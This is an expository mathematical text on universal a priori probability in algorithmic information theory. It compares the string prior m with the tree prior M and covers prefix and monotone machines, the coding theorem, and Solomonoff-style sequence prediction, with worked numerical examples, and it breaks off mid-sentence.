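# Universal a priori probability on finite strings and on the binary tree, as priors for sequence prediction

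## Strings, infinite sequences and what a prior has to do

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Universal a priori probability, one of the theory's central notions, assigns probabilities to data before any data have arrived. It gives more probability to data that a computer can produce from short programs, and no other assignment of the same computational kind exceeds it by more than a constant factor. The theory has two such assignments, or priors. The string prior, m, gives each finite string of bits a probability as a complete object, while the tree prior, M, gives each string the probability that a growing sequence of bits begins with it.

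The logarithms of m and M are close on most strings, but the two priors can give very different forecasts. Suppose a source has emitted a thousand zeros and we want the probability that the next bit is a 1. The obvious method is to divide the probability of a thousand zeros followed by a 1 by the probability of a thousand zeros. As the run of zeros lengthens, this ratio tends to zero with M but stays above a fixed positive constant with m. The results differ because m gives the probability that the output is exactly a thousand zeros, while M gives the probability that it begins with them.

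### Complete strings and nodes of a tree

A string is a finite run of bits, possibly empty, and a sequence is an infinite one. A string x is a prefix of xy, the string formed by x followed by y. The strings form the binary tree, in which the root is the empty string and every string x has two children, x0 and x1. A sequence is an endless path down from the root, and the sequences that pass through the node x are the ones that begin with x. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) calls this set of sequences a cylinder set. Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, the main textbook used below, call it an interval. The name makes sense if we read a sequence as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, since the sequences through the node 01 then fill the stretch from 1/4 to 1/2.

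A prior can assign probability to complete strings or to paths through the binary tree. If the outcomes are complete strings, "00" and "000" are mutually exclusive, so probability assigned to one is unavailable to the other. If the outcomes are paths, every path through 000 also goes through 00, so the probability of going through 000 is included in the probability of going through 00.

A discrete semimeasure spreads probability over complete strings. It is a function p that gives every string a non-negative weight, with

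Σ p(x) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over all strings x.

A continuous semimeasure spreads probability over the nodes. It is a non-negative function a with

a(root) ≤ 1 and a(x) ≥ a(x0) + a(x1) for every string x.

If both inequalities are equalities, a is a measure, that is, an ordinary probability distribution over sequences. (Some authors insist on a(root) = 1 for semimeasures too. Since the theory ignores constant factors, little hangs on it.)

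The first two levels of the tree are enough to show how discrete and continuous semimeasures differ. Together with the root, they contain seven strings: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. One discrete semimeasure gives each of them 1/8, for a total of 7/8, and the missing 1/8 is the probability that no string comes out. One continuous semimeasure gives 1 to the root, 0.6 to node 0 and 0.3 to node 1, so 0.1 stops at the root. It gives 0.5 to 00 and 0.1 to 01, so nothing stops at node 0. It gives 0.1 each to 10 and 11, so another 0.1 stops at node 1. These seven values add up to 2.7, which is allowed because the events overlap, but the total across any one level cannot exceed 1. A fair coin gives 2^(−n) to every node at depth n, so each level adds up to exactly 1 and the sum over the whole tree is infinite.

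*The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (Andreev and Kumok, 2018) describes a continuous semimeasure a as a flow. One unit arrives at the root, and each node passes part of what it receives to its two children and keeps the rest. The amount kept at x, a(x) − a(x0) − a(x1), is the defect at x.

Discrete and continuous semimeasures correspond to two kinds of coin-tossing program. A program that writes out a string all at once and halts gives rise to a discrete semimeasure. A program that emits its output bit by bit, without ever signalling that it has finished, gives rise to a continuous one. In the continuous case, a(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, and the defect at x is the probability that the output is x and nothing more ever follows. Shen and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two kinds, which is easy to do because both are functions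 from strings to numbers.

### Prediction by ratio

On the tree, a forecast is a division. Given that the path has reached x, the probability that the next bit is b is

a(b | x) = a(xb) / a(x).

In the example above, after a 0 the forecast is 5/6 for another 0 and 1/6 for a 1. After a 1 it is 1/3 for each bit, and the remaining 1/3 is the chance that the output has ended. The product of the ratios along a path is the value at its end divided by the value at the root, so choosing a continuous semimeasure is equivalent to choosing a rule for forecasting bit by bit.

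For a discrete semimeasure p, dividing the weight of a longer string by the weight of its prefix does not give the probability of the next bit. With 1/8 on each of the seven strings, p(00)/p(0) and p(01)/p(0) are both 1, so the two ratios sum to 2. They are not conditional probabilities because p treats 0, 00 and 01 as mutually exclusive outcomes, so 00 and 01 are not cases of 0.

Where should the values on the tree come from if nobody knows the source? The Bayesian answer is to mix. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, starts from a list of candidate sources ν, gives each a weight w(ν) > 0 with total at most 1, and takes the weighted sum

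ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x).

The forecast ξ(xb)/ξ(x) is then an average of the candidates' forecasts, with weight w(ν)·ν(x)/ξ(x) on candidate ν. These weights follow Bayes' rule, so candidates that assigned a high probability to the observed string x gain weight, and the others lose it.

A simple mixture has two sources, a fair coin with weight 0.99 and a source that emits only zeros with weight 0.01. After ten zeros, the coin's weight has dropped to about 9 per cent, and the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is about 4.4 per cent. After twenty zeros, that probability is roughly one in 21,000. A single 1 would permanently reduce the all-zeros source's weight to zero.

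A mixture can also predict badly. Laplace's classical mixture treats the bits as tosses of a coin of unknown bias and spreads the weight evenly over all biases between 0 and 1. After a thousand zeros, it gives a probability of 1/1002 that the next bit is a 1, which looks sensible. (Laplace applied the rule to 1,826,213 recorded sunrises and put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.) But it gives only about one half to the next thousand bits all being zeros, and zero to the zeros continuing for ever, however many have already appeared. Hutter attributes this to the even spread over a continuum, which puts no weight on the single point "always 0", and Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight of zero. His example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which no number of black ravens can confirm under this prior.

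A prior for prediction has to put some positive weight on every hypothesis that might be true. Solomonoff proposed giving positive weight to everything a computer can generate, with more weight for simpler sources. A single function then has to predict both regular and random terms, even within one sequence. In an example from *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021), every second term of a sequence is the next digit of π, and the terms between are random decimal digits. The ratios of M, in its version for decimal digits, tend to 0.1 for each digit at the random places and to 1 for the correct digit at the others, even though the predictor is not told that the sequence contains π.

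### Approximation from below, and domination

A mixture over everything a computer can generate requires a precisely defined class. The class that works is defined by lower semicomputability, a somewhat weaker condition than computability. A function on strings is lower semicomputable if some program, given x, prints an endless non-decreasing list of fractions that converges to the function's value at x. The program need not give any bound on how far the latest fraction is from that value.

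The standard example of a number that a program can approximate from below is the probability that a given coin-tossing program halts. We can simulate the program for n steps under every possible outcome of the tosses and add up the probabilities of the runs that have halted by then. This total never decreases as n grows, and it converges to the halting probability. But there may be no way to tell, at any stage, whether the runs still going will halt later. A number is computable if a program can approximate it from above as well as from below, and so to any desired accuracy.

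We need semimeasures because the approximation is one-sided. Shen and colleagues prove that if a lower semicomputable function on the tree is a measure, with every inequality an equality, then it is computable. The root has the value 1, which gives the first upper bound. Given an upper bound for x, subtracting a lower bound for x0 gives an upper bound for x1, and vice versa. Repeating this down the tree gives upper bounds for every node, and these converge to the true values as the lower bounds improve. To include noncomputable functions while keeping approximation from below, we therefore have to allow strict inequalities, so that the probabilities can sum to less than 1.

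Next comes the sense in which one prior can be better than another. A function a dominates a function b if there is one constant c > 0 such that

a(x) ≥ c·b(x) for every string x.

A mixture dominates each of its members, with the member's weight as the constant, because the other terms of the sum are never negative. A universal semimeasure is lower semicomputable and dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure of its own kind, discrete or continuous. A mixture m of all lower semicomputable discrete semimeasures is universal, and so is a mixture M of all the continuous ones. For M, *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives the constant for a source ρ as 2^(−K(ρ)), up to a fixed factor, where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for ρ. M can therefore fall below ρ by only a small factor when ρ is simple.

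Domination is a one-sided guarantee. Shen and colleagues illustrate this for m with a black box that prints a number. If the box contains a coin-tossing program, m may greatly overestimate the probability of a given number, but it can underestimate that probability by at most a constant factor.

Any two universal semimeasures of the same kind dominate each other, so they agree up to constant factors. We write f ≍ g when each of f and g is at most a constant times the other, with constants that do not depend on the string. The string prior and the tree prior are each a family of functions, with one function for each choice of universal machine.

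There are two arguments for ignoring a constant factor. First, its logarithm is a fixed number of bits, which matters less and less as the data grow. Shen and colleagues expect the choice between two natural programming languages to make a difference of some hundreds or thousands of bits, compared with about 100,000 for the text of a long novel. Hutter would accept an additive constant of 100, perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. Second, according to Shen and colleagues, nobody has managed to build a reasonable theory with any finer precision.

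If two versions of M differ by a factor of up to 4 in either direction, their forecasts for one particular bit can differ by a factor of up to 16. By choosing an odd enough universal machine, one can raise or lower the probability of any single string at will. Neither prior therefore gives a definite answer to the puzzle for exactly one thousand zeros. The theory can determine how the answer changes as the run of zeros grows, and this behaviour differs between the two priors.

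### History and notation

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed assigning sequences of symbols a priori probabilities according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them. He offered several models, thought they were probably equivalent, and admitted in the abstract that he had "few rigorous results". Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the related notion of complexity and published it in 1965. According to Shen and colleagues, his mention of Solomonoff made the earlier work popular. The tree prior was the first of the two priors to get a rigorous form. Zvonkin and Levin treated it in 1970, in the earliest paper Hutter cites for proven results about M.

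The string prior followed a few years later. Uspensky and Shen (1996), in *Relations Between Varieties of Kolmogorov Complexities*, date complexities by first publication. They credit Levin with −log M in 1973 and with prefix complexity, which is −log m up to a constant, in 1974, and they say that Chaitin reinvented prefix complexity in 1975. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) traces discrete semimeasures to Levin, to a 1974 paper by Gács, and independently to Chaitin.

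Notation is inconsistent across papers, so readers need to check the definitions in each one. Shen and colleagues write a for the tree prior, KA for its negative logarithm, and KM for monotone complexity, which is a different quantity. Andreev and Kumok use KM for the negative logarithm of the tree prior. In May 2021, Gács changed the symbol for prefix complexity in his lecture notes from H to K, which had until then meant Kolmogorov's original complexity. Some papers use m for 2^(−Km(x)), which is neither of the two priors and is always written out below. All logarithms are to base 2.

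| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere also |
|---|---|---|
| m(x) | string prior: the largest lower semicomputable discrete semimeasure, up to a constant factor | **m** |
| M(x) | tree prior: the largest lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure, up to a constant factor; also called the Solomonoff prior | a, **a** |
| K(x) | prefix complexity: length of the shortest self-delimiting program (one that marks its own end) that prints x and halts | KP, H |
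| KM(x) | a priori complexity: −log M(x) | KA |
| Km(x) | monotone complexity: length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, whether or not it halts | KM |

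## The universal prior on finite strings

Up to a constant factor, the string prior m(x) is the probability that a universal computer prints x and halts when coin tosses supply its program. The probabilities of all the programs must add up to at most 1, but on an ordinary computer their sum can exceed 1. The definition therefore uses a computer whose programs mark their own ends.

### Prefix machines and the Kraft inequality

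A prefix machine reads its program one bit at a time, and only when the computation requires another bit. If it prints a string and halts, the bits it has read are the program. Suppose it halts after reading 0110. Then 01101 is not a program, because the machine never reads the fifth bit, and 011 is not one either, because the machine goes on to read a fourth. So no halting program is the beginning of another. We call a set of strings with this property prefix-free.

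If a fair coin supplies the bits, the machine runs the program p with probability 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the length of p. Different programs are mutually exclusive outcomes of the tosses, so their probabilities add. If the machine instead relied on an external end marker, every string could be a program. The programs of each length would then have a total weight of 1, so the sum over all lengths would diverge.

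The Kraft inequality gives the exact condition. There is a prefix-free set of strings with lengths l₁, l₂, … if and only if

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

For the "only if" half, each string p corresponds to an interval of length 2^(−|p|) between 0 and 1. Two intervals overlap only if one string is a prefix of the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set are disjoint and their lengths sum to at most 1. For the "if" half, we sort the lengths in increasing order and cut intervals of the required sizes one after another from the left end. The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 give the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111, a code that Bédard (2025) uses as an example in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*.

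The first half guarantees that the output probabilities of a prefix machine form a discrete semimeasure. The second half lets us design programs by choosing only their lengths, as long as their total weight is at most 1.

Marking the end of a program takes some bits. A program that contains x literally must also encode the length of x, so K(x) is at most |x| + K(|x|) plus a constant. Gács shows that this bound is exact, up to a constant, for most strings of each length.

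K is defined using a universal prefix machine U, which can imitate every other prefix machine T. For each T there is a fixed string r such that U does with r followed by q what T does with q. The shortest program for x on U is therefore at most |r| bits longer than the shortest one on T. To build U, Gács goes through all computable partial functions and suppresses any output that would make one halting program the beginning of another, which leaves functions that are already self-delimiting unchanged.

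### Two constructions of m

The first construction adds up the probabilities of all programs that print x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over all p with U(p) = x.

We can approximate P(x) from below in the same way as a halting probability, counting only the runs that print x.

Bédard proves in two steps that P dominates every lower semicomputable discrete semimeasure ν. First, some prefix machine T has exactly ν as its output distribution. Whenever the approximation to ν(x) rises, T reserves for x the next unused stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the rise. The interval is long enough because the values of ν add up to at most 1. T treats the coin tosses as the binary digits of a random point and prints x once the digits read so far place the point inside a stretch reserved for x. Second, the first tosses that U reads form the string r for T with probability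 2^(−|r|), and from then on U behaves as T. Hence

P(x) ≥ 2^(−|r|)·ν(x) for every x.

The second construction is a weighted sum. If ν₁, ν₂, … is a list of all lower semicomputable discrete semimeasures, we set

m(x) = Σ 2^(−i)·νᵢ(x).

Like any mixture, m dominates each member νᵢ with that member's weight, here 2^(−i), as the constant. The members are hard to list because no general method can determine from a program whether the function it approximates will stay within a total of 1. Gács instead takes every program that approximates some function from below and follows its approximations for as long as their total is at most 1. If the next step would exceed 1, he keeps the last acceptable values permanently. Every program then yields a semimeasure, and programs that already yielded one are unaffected, so the list is complete and a computer can approximate the whole sum from below.

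P and the weighted sum are both universal, so P ≍ m. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the class they dominate includes every distribution with computable parameters that has a name or that anyone has ever considered.

No computable semimeasure dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, as m does. Given a computable semimeasure p, we can search at each step k = 1, 2, … for a new string x_k with p(x_k) < 4^(−k). Such a string always exists because the values of p have a finite sum. The semimeasure that puts 2^(−k) on each x_k is lower semicomputable, and it exceeds p by a factor of more than 2^k at x_k, so p does not dominate it.

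The values of m therefore sum to less than 1, because a lower semicomputable discrete semimeasure with a total of 1 would be computable, just as a lower semicomputable measure on the tree is. This is why *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) adds that the "universal a priori probability" is not, strictly speaking, a probability.

### The coding theorem

The coding theorem connects m with the length of the shortest program:

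m(x) ≍ 2^(−K(x)), or equivalently K(x) = −log m(x) up to an additive constant.

One direction is immediate. The shortest program for x is one of the programs in the sum P(x), so 2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x).

The other direction needs an argument, because x may have many programs. Bédard imagines a string with three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer. Together they contribute 5·2^(−K(x)). So far, we have not ruled out that this factor could grow without limit for longer strings. To do so, we construct a prefix machine T on which every string x has a program of length at most −log P(x) + 2.

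If P were computable, the Kraft inequality would give us such programs directly. We can only approximate P from below, so T has to assign codewords provisionally and issue new ones as the approximations improve. Bédard's version works as follows.

1. T runs all programs of U in parallel and keeps a running total S(x) of the weights of those that have printed x.
2. Let 2^(−i) be the largest power of two that S(x) has reached. Each time this power changes, T gives x a new codeword of length i + 1.
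3. The new codeword is the leftmost node at depth i + 1 of the binary tree that is neither above nor below a codeword already in use.

His example has five programs, which halt in this order:

| Program of U | Output | Running total for that output | New codeword on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 01 | 1/16 | 00000 |
| 00110 | 11011 | 1/32 | 000010 |
| 000 | 1 | 1/8 | 0001 |
| 011101 | 11011 | 3/64 | none |
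| 111 | 11011 | 11/64 | 0010 |

The fourth program raises the total for 11011 from 1/32 to 3/64, which is still below 1/16, so T assigns no new codeword. The fifth program raises the total above 1/8, and T assigns 11011 a four-bit codeword. The earlier codeword, 000010, still decodes to 11011, so its part of the code space can't be used for another codeword.

Does the tree have room for all this waste? The codewords of x have different lengths, and the shortest has length i + 1 for the final value of i. Their total weight is therefore less than

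2^(−i−1) + 2^(−i−2) + 2^(−i−3) + … = 2^(−i) ≤ P(x).

Summed over all strings, the codewords use less than the sum of P, which is at most 1.

The Kraft construction sorted the lengths first, but here the requests arrive in no particular order. According to *Information vs Dimension* (2024), Levin, Schnorr and Chaitin independently observed that careful book-keeping solves this problem. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) treats it as memory allocation in which allocated segments are never freed. Under the leftmost rule, the free segments always have different sizes, each a power of two. If a request for 2^(−k) found no segment large enough, all the free segments would be smaller than 2^(−k) and, being different powers of two, would add up to less than 2^(−k). The request would then bring the total requested above 1, which we have just ruled out.

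To decode a codeword, T repeats the allocation until that codeword comes up and then prints the string attached to it. It reads another bit only when it has found a codeword that extends the bits read so far, so T really is a prefix machine. Since S(x) never reaches 2^(−i+1), P(x) is at most 2^(−i+1), and the codeword of length i + 1 has at most −log P(x) + 2 bits. U can imitate T at a cost of |r| bits, so

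K(x) ≤ −log P(x) + 2 + |r|,

and this completes the proof. The same theorem holds when the machine receives a second string y as side information, with K(x|y) and m(x|y) in place of K(x) and m(x). *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) proves it with a similar allocation of intervals.

The theorem means that a single shortest program contributes at least a constant fraction of the total probability of x. The proof guarantees only one part in 2^(|r|+2), but this fraction is the same for every string. A string therefore cannot become probable just by having many long programs. If a million programs of length 1,000 print x, then P(x) is at least about 2^(−980), and x must have a program of about 980 bits plus a constant. Gács also deduces that the number of shortest programs for any string is below a fixed bound.

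In *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*, Bauwens (2020) calls the equivalence of the probabilistic and program-length definitions the most fundamental result about prefix complexity. He traces the semimeasure definition to Levin's 1971 doctoral thesis, which remained unpublished for a long time, and credits Chaitin with the first published proof of the equivalence. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Chaitin also credited N. Pippenger.

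The coding theorem also shows that two definitions of K agree up to a constant. Some definitions let a machine finish without waiting for a bit it has requested, if the bit would not have changed the output. Bauwens knows of no direct proof that this version agrees with the usual one. The standard proof shows that both equal −log m up to a constant. The tree prior has no counterpart to the coding theorem, which will matter when we try to predict from shortest programs alone.

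### The probability of a run of zeros

Write 0ⁿ for the string of n zeros. A short fixed program converts the number n into 0ⁿ, and another counts the zeros to recover n. A computable conversion can raise prefix complexity by at most a constant, a fact that *Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) lists among the basic properties of K. So K(0ⁿ) and K(n) differ by at most a constant, and

m(0ⁿ) ≍ 2^(−K(n)).

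Among the strings of length n, none has a larger m(x) than 0ⁿ by more than a constant factor. The sum of m(x) over all strings x of length n is, as a function of n, a lower semicomputable discrete semimeasure, so it is at most a constant times m(n), where n is itself written as a string. Since m(0ⁿ) is within a constant factor of m(n), 0ⁿ alone has at least a constant fraction of the total probability of all 2ⁿ strings of its length.

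How large m(0ⁿ) is depends on how easily we can describe n. Take n = 2^k. To describe n we need only describe k, so m(0ⁿ) ≍ m(k). With the upper bound K(k) ≤ log k + 2 log log k plus a constant, this is at least a constant times

1 / (log n · (log log n)²).

For n = 2^1000, the bound on K(1000) comes to about 17 bits plus the constant.

A typical n between 2^k and 2^(k+1) gets far less. There are 2^k numbers in this range, and by the domination argument we have just used their total weight is at most a constant times m(k). The average weight is thus of the order of 2^(−k)·m(k), and Gács shows that most of the numbers have about this weight. For a typical n we therefore have

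m(0ⁿ) ≍ m(k)/n, with k = log n rounded down.

A run whose length n is a power of two is more probable than a typical run of roughly the same length by a factor of order n. Near n = 2^1000, this factor is 2^1000, up to a multiplicative constant.

The values m(0ⁿ) therefore jump up at powers of two and other numbers with short descriptions, such as 10^300, so a long run of zeros can be much more probable than a shorter one. This cannot happen on the tree, since every sequence that begins with the longer run also begins with the shorter one. Between the peaks, m(0ⁿ) must often lie below 1/n, because the sum of all the m(0ⁿ) is at most 1, while the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. We cannot compute the values exactly. Gács gives log n + 2 log log n as a computable upper bound on K(n), up to a constant, and notes that such bounds can be improved but never become sharp for all large n.

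### What the string prior is for

The string prior suits problems in which the outcome is a complete finite object. One such problem is to judge whether a given string could plausibly have come from a given distribution μ. Consider a bet that pays m(x)/μ(x) if the outcome is x. If μ is correct, the expected payment is

Σ μ(x)·m(x)/μ(x) = Σ m(x) ≤ 1,

so anyone who believes in μ should be willing to sell the bet for 1. By the coding theorem, the payment is about 2^k if x has a program k bits shorter than −log μ(x). The payment is large exactly when x is much simpler than μ would lead us to expect.

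Gács applies this to a puzzle of Levin's. In 30 consecutive elections, the ruling party's share of the vote begins with 0.99, and in every second election the next digit is the corresponding digit of π. If the elections were fair, as the government says, every run of 30 such digits would be equally likely, with probability 10^(−30). We cannot plausibly claim to have thought of a bet on π in advance, but the bet above is defined without reference to π. It pays at least a constant times 10^15, because a short program can supply half of the digits. Gács uses the conditional version of m because the number of elections is known. The constant could cancel this payoff, since fifteen decimal digits amount to about 50 bits and a program for π could be longer than that on many machines. The argument becomes compelling only as the number of elections grows.

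An unordered collection of strings is a second case. Suppose we have a set of acceptable sentences from some language and want the probability that a new string is the next one. Multiplying the values of m for the separate strings would be useless, since the forecast for the next string would still be m, however many we had seen. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, instead assumes that one unknown source generated all the strings D₁, …, Dₙ independently. He takes the product within each candidate semimeasure Pⱼ and then mixes:

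P(D₁, …, Dₙ) = Σ aⱼ·Pⱼ(D₁)·…·Pⱼ(Dₙ),

where aⱼ is 2 to the minus the length of the shortest description of Pⱼ. The forecast for a new string D is the value with D included, divided by the value without it. For a single string the formula reduces to the weighted sum that defines m.

For example, two candidates start with equal weights. One gives probability 1/2 each to 00 and 11, and the other gives 1/4 to each of the four two-bit strings. After we observe 00, 11 and 00, the candidates have assigned 1/8 and 1/64 to the data, so their weights are now 8/9 and 1/9. The forecast for the next string is 17/36 for 11 and 1/36 for 01. Both are valid conditional probabilities because the next string is a new draw from the source rather than a continuation of an old string.

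Solomonoff also shows that if the true source has a description of k bits, the expected squared error, summed over all the symbols of all the strings and the marks that end them, is below k ln 2. He extends the method to questions and answers, where the bound also applies. A system that has learned to answer questions about algebra may start making many mistakes when the questions turn to linguistics. This is consistent with the bound because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, so k is larger.

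The third use is to weight hypotheses. A hypothesis that a computer can work with is a program, which is a finite string even if it describes an infinite sequence. We can therefore give each hypothesis H the prior weight 2^(−K(H)), and the Kraft inequality keeps the total within 1. By domination, any other lower semicomputable set of weights exceeds this one by at most a constant factor on every hypothesis. The tree prior, written as a mixture, can take its weights from m in this way.

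Vitányi and Li recommend the same prior for choosing a single hypothesis, in a 2000 paper whose abstract Bédard reprints. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises K(H) − log H(x), where H(x) is the probability that H assigns to the data x. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to describe the data using that hypothesis. For twenty zeros in a row, the second term is 20 bits for a fair coin and zero for the hypothesis "always 0", so "always 0" is better unless its description is at least 20 bits longer than the coin's.

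## The universal prior on the binary tree

The tree prior comes from machines that output one bit at a time and never have to halt, whereas the string prior comes from programs that halt once they finish their output.

### Monotone machines

A monotone machine has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a work tape for everything else. It moves along the input and output tapes in one direction, so it cannot delete or change a bit it has written. Further input can therefore only lengthen the output. If the input 01 produces 110, every input that begins with 01 produces an output that begins with 110.

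The machine need not halt. It may write bits forever, with or without reading more input, or it may stop writing after finitely many bits. Suppose it writes 01, then simulates another program and writes another 1 only if that program halts. If that program runs forever, the output remains 01, but the machine never signals that the output is complete, so someone watching the output tape cannot distinguish the end of the output from a long pause.

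### The sum over minimal programs

Let fair coin tosses supply the input of a monotone machine T, and let P_T(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. To calculate it, we add up the probabilities of the minimal programs for x:

P_T(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over all minimal p for x.

A program p is minimal for x if T's output on p begins with x and its output on every shorter prefix of p does not. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter (2005) describes p as the input the machine has read when it writes the last bit of x.

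A small machine shows how the sum works. If its first input bit is 0, it writes zeros forever. If its input begins with 10, it copies the rest of the input to the output. If its input begins with 11, it writes 01 and stops.

| x | Minimal programs for x | P_T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 11, 100 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 |
| 1 | 101 | 1/8 |
| 00 | 0, 1000 | 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 |
| 01 | 11, 1001 | 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 |
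| 010 | 10010 | 1/32 |
| 011 | 10011 | 1/32 |

The inputs 110 and 111 also produce 01, but the probability of 11 already includes theirs, so the sum contains only minimal programs. The minimal programs for any one x form a prefix-free set, so by the Kraft inequality their probabilities sum to at most 1. But the same program can be minimal for many nodes. The program 0 contributes 1/2 to 0, 00, 000 and every longer run of zeros, whereas a program of a prefix machine contributes to only one string.

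P_T is a continuous semimeasure. Every output begins with the empty string, so P_T(root) = 1. An output that begins with x0 or x1 also begins with x, and no output begins with both x0 and x1. Therefore

P_T(x) ≥ P_T(x0) + P_T(x1).

In the table, the two sides are equal at node 0. At node 01 they are 5/16 and 1/16, and the difference of 1/4 is the probability of the program 11, which stops there. P_T is also lower semicomputable. We can approximate it by simulating T, as we would a halting probability, and the running total never falls because T never retracts a bit.

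To define M, we build a universal monotone machine U by listing all monotone machines T₁, T₂, … and giving each Tᵢ a self-delimiting codeword cᵢ. When the input is cᵢ followed by p, U does what Tᵢ does with p. The Solomonoff form of the tree prior is M(x) = P_U(x). Hutter notes that every program consistent with the data contributes to this sum, as Epicurus recommended for explanations, and that shorter programs contribute more, as Occam's razor requires.

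### Why programs that never halt must count

If we counted only the programs that halt, the value at x would be the probability that a halting program prints x or an extension of x. This value tends to zero along any infinite sequence, because the probabilities of all the output strings sum to at most 1 and each string drops out of the sum once x is longer than it. The sequence of endless zeros would therefore have probability zero, as it does in Laplace's mixture, even though a very short program generates it.

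To predict a long run of zeros with halting programs, we would need a separate program for each stopping point, and each would have to specify where to stop. A program that never halts doesn't have to specify this. It counts towards 0ⁿ as soon as it has written n zeros, whatever it does later.

No general method can identify the programs that write for ever, so we cannot go to the other extreme and admit only those. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the corresponding point about semimeasures, that we cannot determine which programs compute true probability measures and so cannot filter out the others. The definition of M avoids the problem because a program's contribution to M(x) depends only on whether x eventually appears.

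### A machine for every semimeasure

Each monotone machine gives a lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure. The converse also holds, and *On empirical meaning of randomness with respect to a real parameter* (2008) credits it to Zvonkin and Levin: for every such semimeasure, some machine supplied with fair coin tosses has it as its output distribution. (The root is an exception. A machine always gives it the value 1, but a semimeasure may give it less. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* corrects a standard textbook theorem on this point, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) repeats the caveat.)

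The construction is easiest for a computable measure. Shen and colleagues give the example of using a fair coin to simulate a biased one that gives 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. We treat the fair tosses as the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1, and we write 0 if the point lies below 2/3 and 1 if it lies above. If the first toss is 0, the point is below 1/2, so we write 0. If the tosses begin with 11, the point is above 3/4, so we write 1. If they begin with 10, we need more tosses. For the second output bit, we divide each of the two parts in the ratio 2:1, and so on. The output stalls only if the point falls exactly on a boundary, which has probability zero.

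If we can only approximate a semimeasure a from below, we do not know the boundaries in advance. Shen and colleagues compare the task to allocating space to a hierarchy of organisations. Organisations 0 and 1 request parts of the interval from 0 to 1, divisions 00 and 01 request parts of the space allocated to organisation 0, and so on down the tree. Requests may increase over time, but space that has been allocated cannot be taken back.

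For example, the approximations might develop as follows.

1. The approximation to a(0) reaches 1/4, and node 0 receives the stretch from 0 to 1/4.
2. The approximation to a(1) reaches 1/4, and node 1 receives the stretch from 1/4 to 1/2.
3. The approximation to a(0) rises to 1/2, and node 0 also receives the stretch from 1/2 to 3/4.
4. The approximation to a(00) reaches 3/8, and node 00 receives the stretches from 0 to 1/4 and from 1/2 to 5/8, both of which already belong to node 0.

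If the tosses begin with 100, the random point lies between 1/2 and 5/8. The machine writes a 0 after step 3 and another 0 after step 4. It never has to withdraw a bit, because a node's space always lies within its parent's. If the approximations temporarily give two children more than their parent, we raise the parent's approximation to the children's total, which cannot exceed the parent's true value because a is a semimeasure.

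The tosses need not be fair. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* proves that any computable input measure yields the same class of semimeasures, provided it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

### Levin's mixture

The second form of the tree prior is a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable continuous semimeasures ν:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν))·ν(x).

We list the semimeasures as ν₁, ν₂, … and define K(νᵢ) as K(i), the prefix complexity of the index i. The same semimeasure may appear many times in the list because many programs can approximate the same function.

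We can build the list by trimming, as for the string prior, but the tree requires an extra step. If a program's approximations give x0 and x1 a total greater than the value at x, we raise the value at x, then the value at its parent if necessary, and so on up to the root. We reject the new approximation only if the value at the root would exceed 1.

The mixture ξ is a lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure. We can approximate K(i) from above, and hence the weights 2^(−K(i)) from below. The weights add up to at most 1, and weighted sums preserve the semimeasure inequality at each node. So ξ belongs to the class that it mixes, which Hutter regards as the distinguishing property of the class. He shows that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. He also considers the larger class of functions that a program can approximate in the limit, with approximations that may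 rise and fall. No semimeasure in this class dominates all the measures in it.

Other positive weights would also give a universal mixture, but they may give some sources extremely small weights. The thousandth semimeasure in the list would receive 2^(−1000) under the weights 2^(−i), but receives at least about 2^(−17), up to a constant factor, under 2^(−K(i)).

The Solomonoff form is already a mixture. Every program that makes U write anything consists of a codeword cᵢ followed by an input for Tᵢ. Grouping the programs by codeword gives

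M(x) = Σ 2^(−|cᵢ|)·P_Tᵢ(x), for every non-empty x.

The small machine above has the same structure. It mixes "always 0" with weight 1/2, a fair coin with weight 1/4, and "01 and nothing more" with weight 1/4. After the data 00, the third hypothesis is ruled out and the first two have weights 8/9 and 1/9. The forecast probability of another 0 is 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18, and dividing P_T(000) = 17/32 by P_T(00) = 9/16 gives the same answer.

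The input of U therefore begins with a codeword that selects a hypothesis, and any further bits supply the randomness for that hypothesis. For the fair coin, these further bits are the data. A single deterministic machine can thus represent every probabilistic source in the class.

The codeword identifies a finite object, the position i in the list, and by the coding theorem 2^(−K(i)) ≍ m(i). Hence

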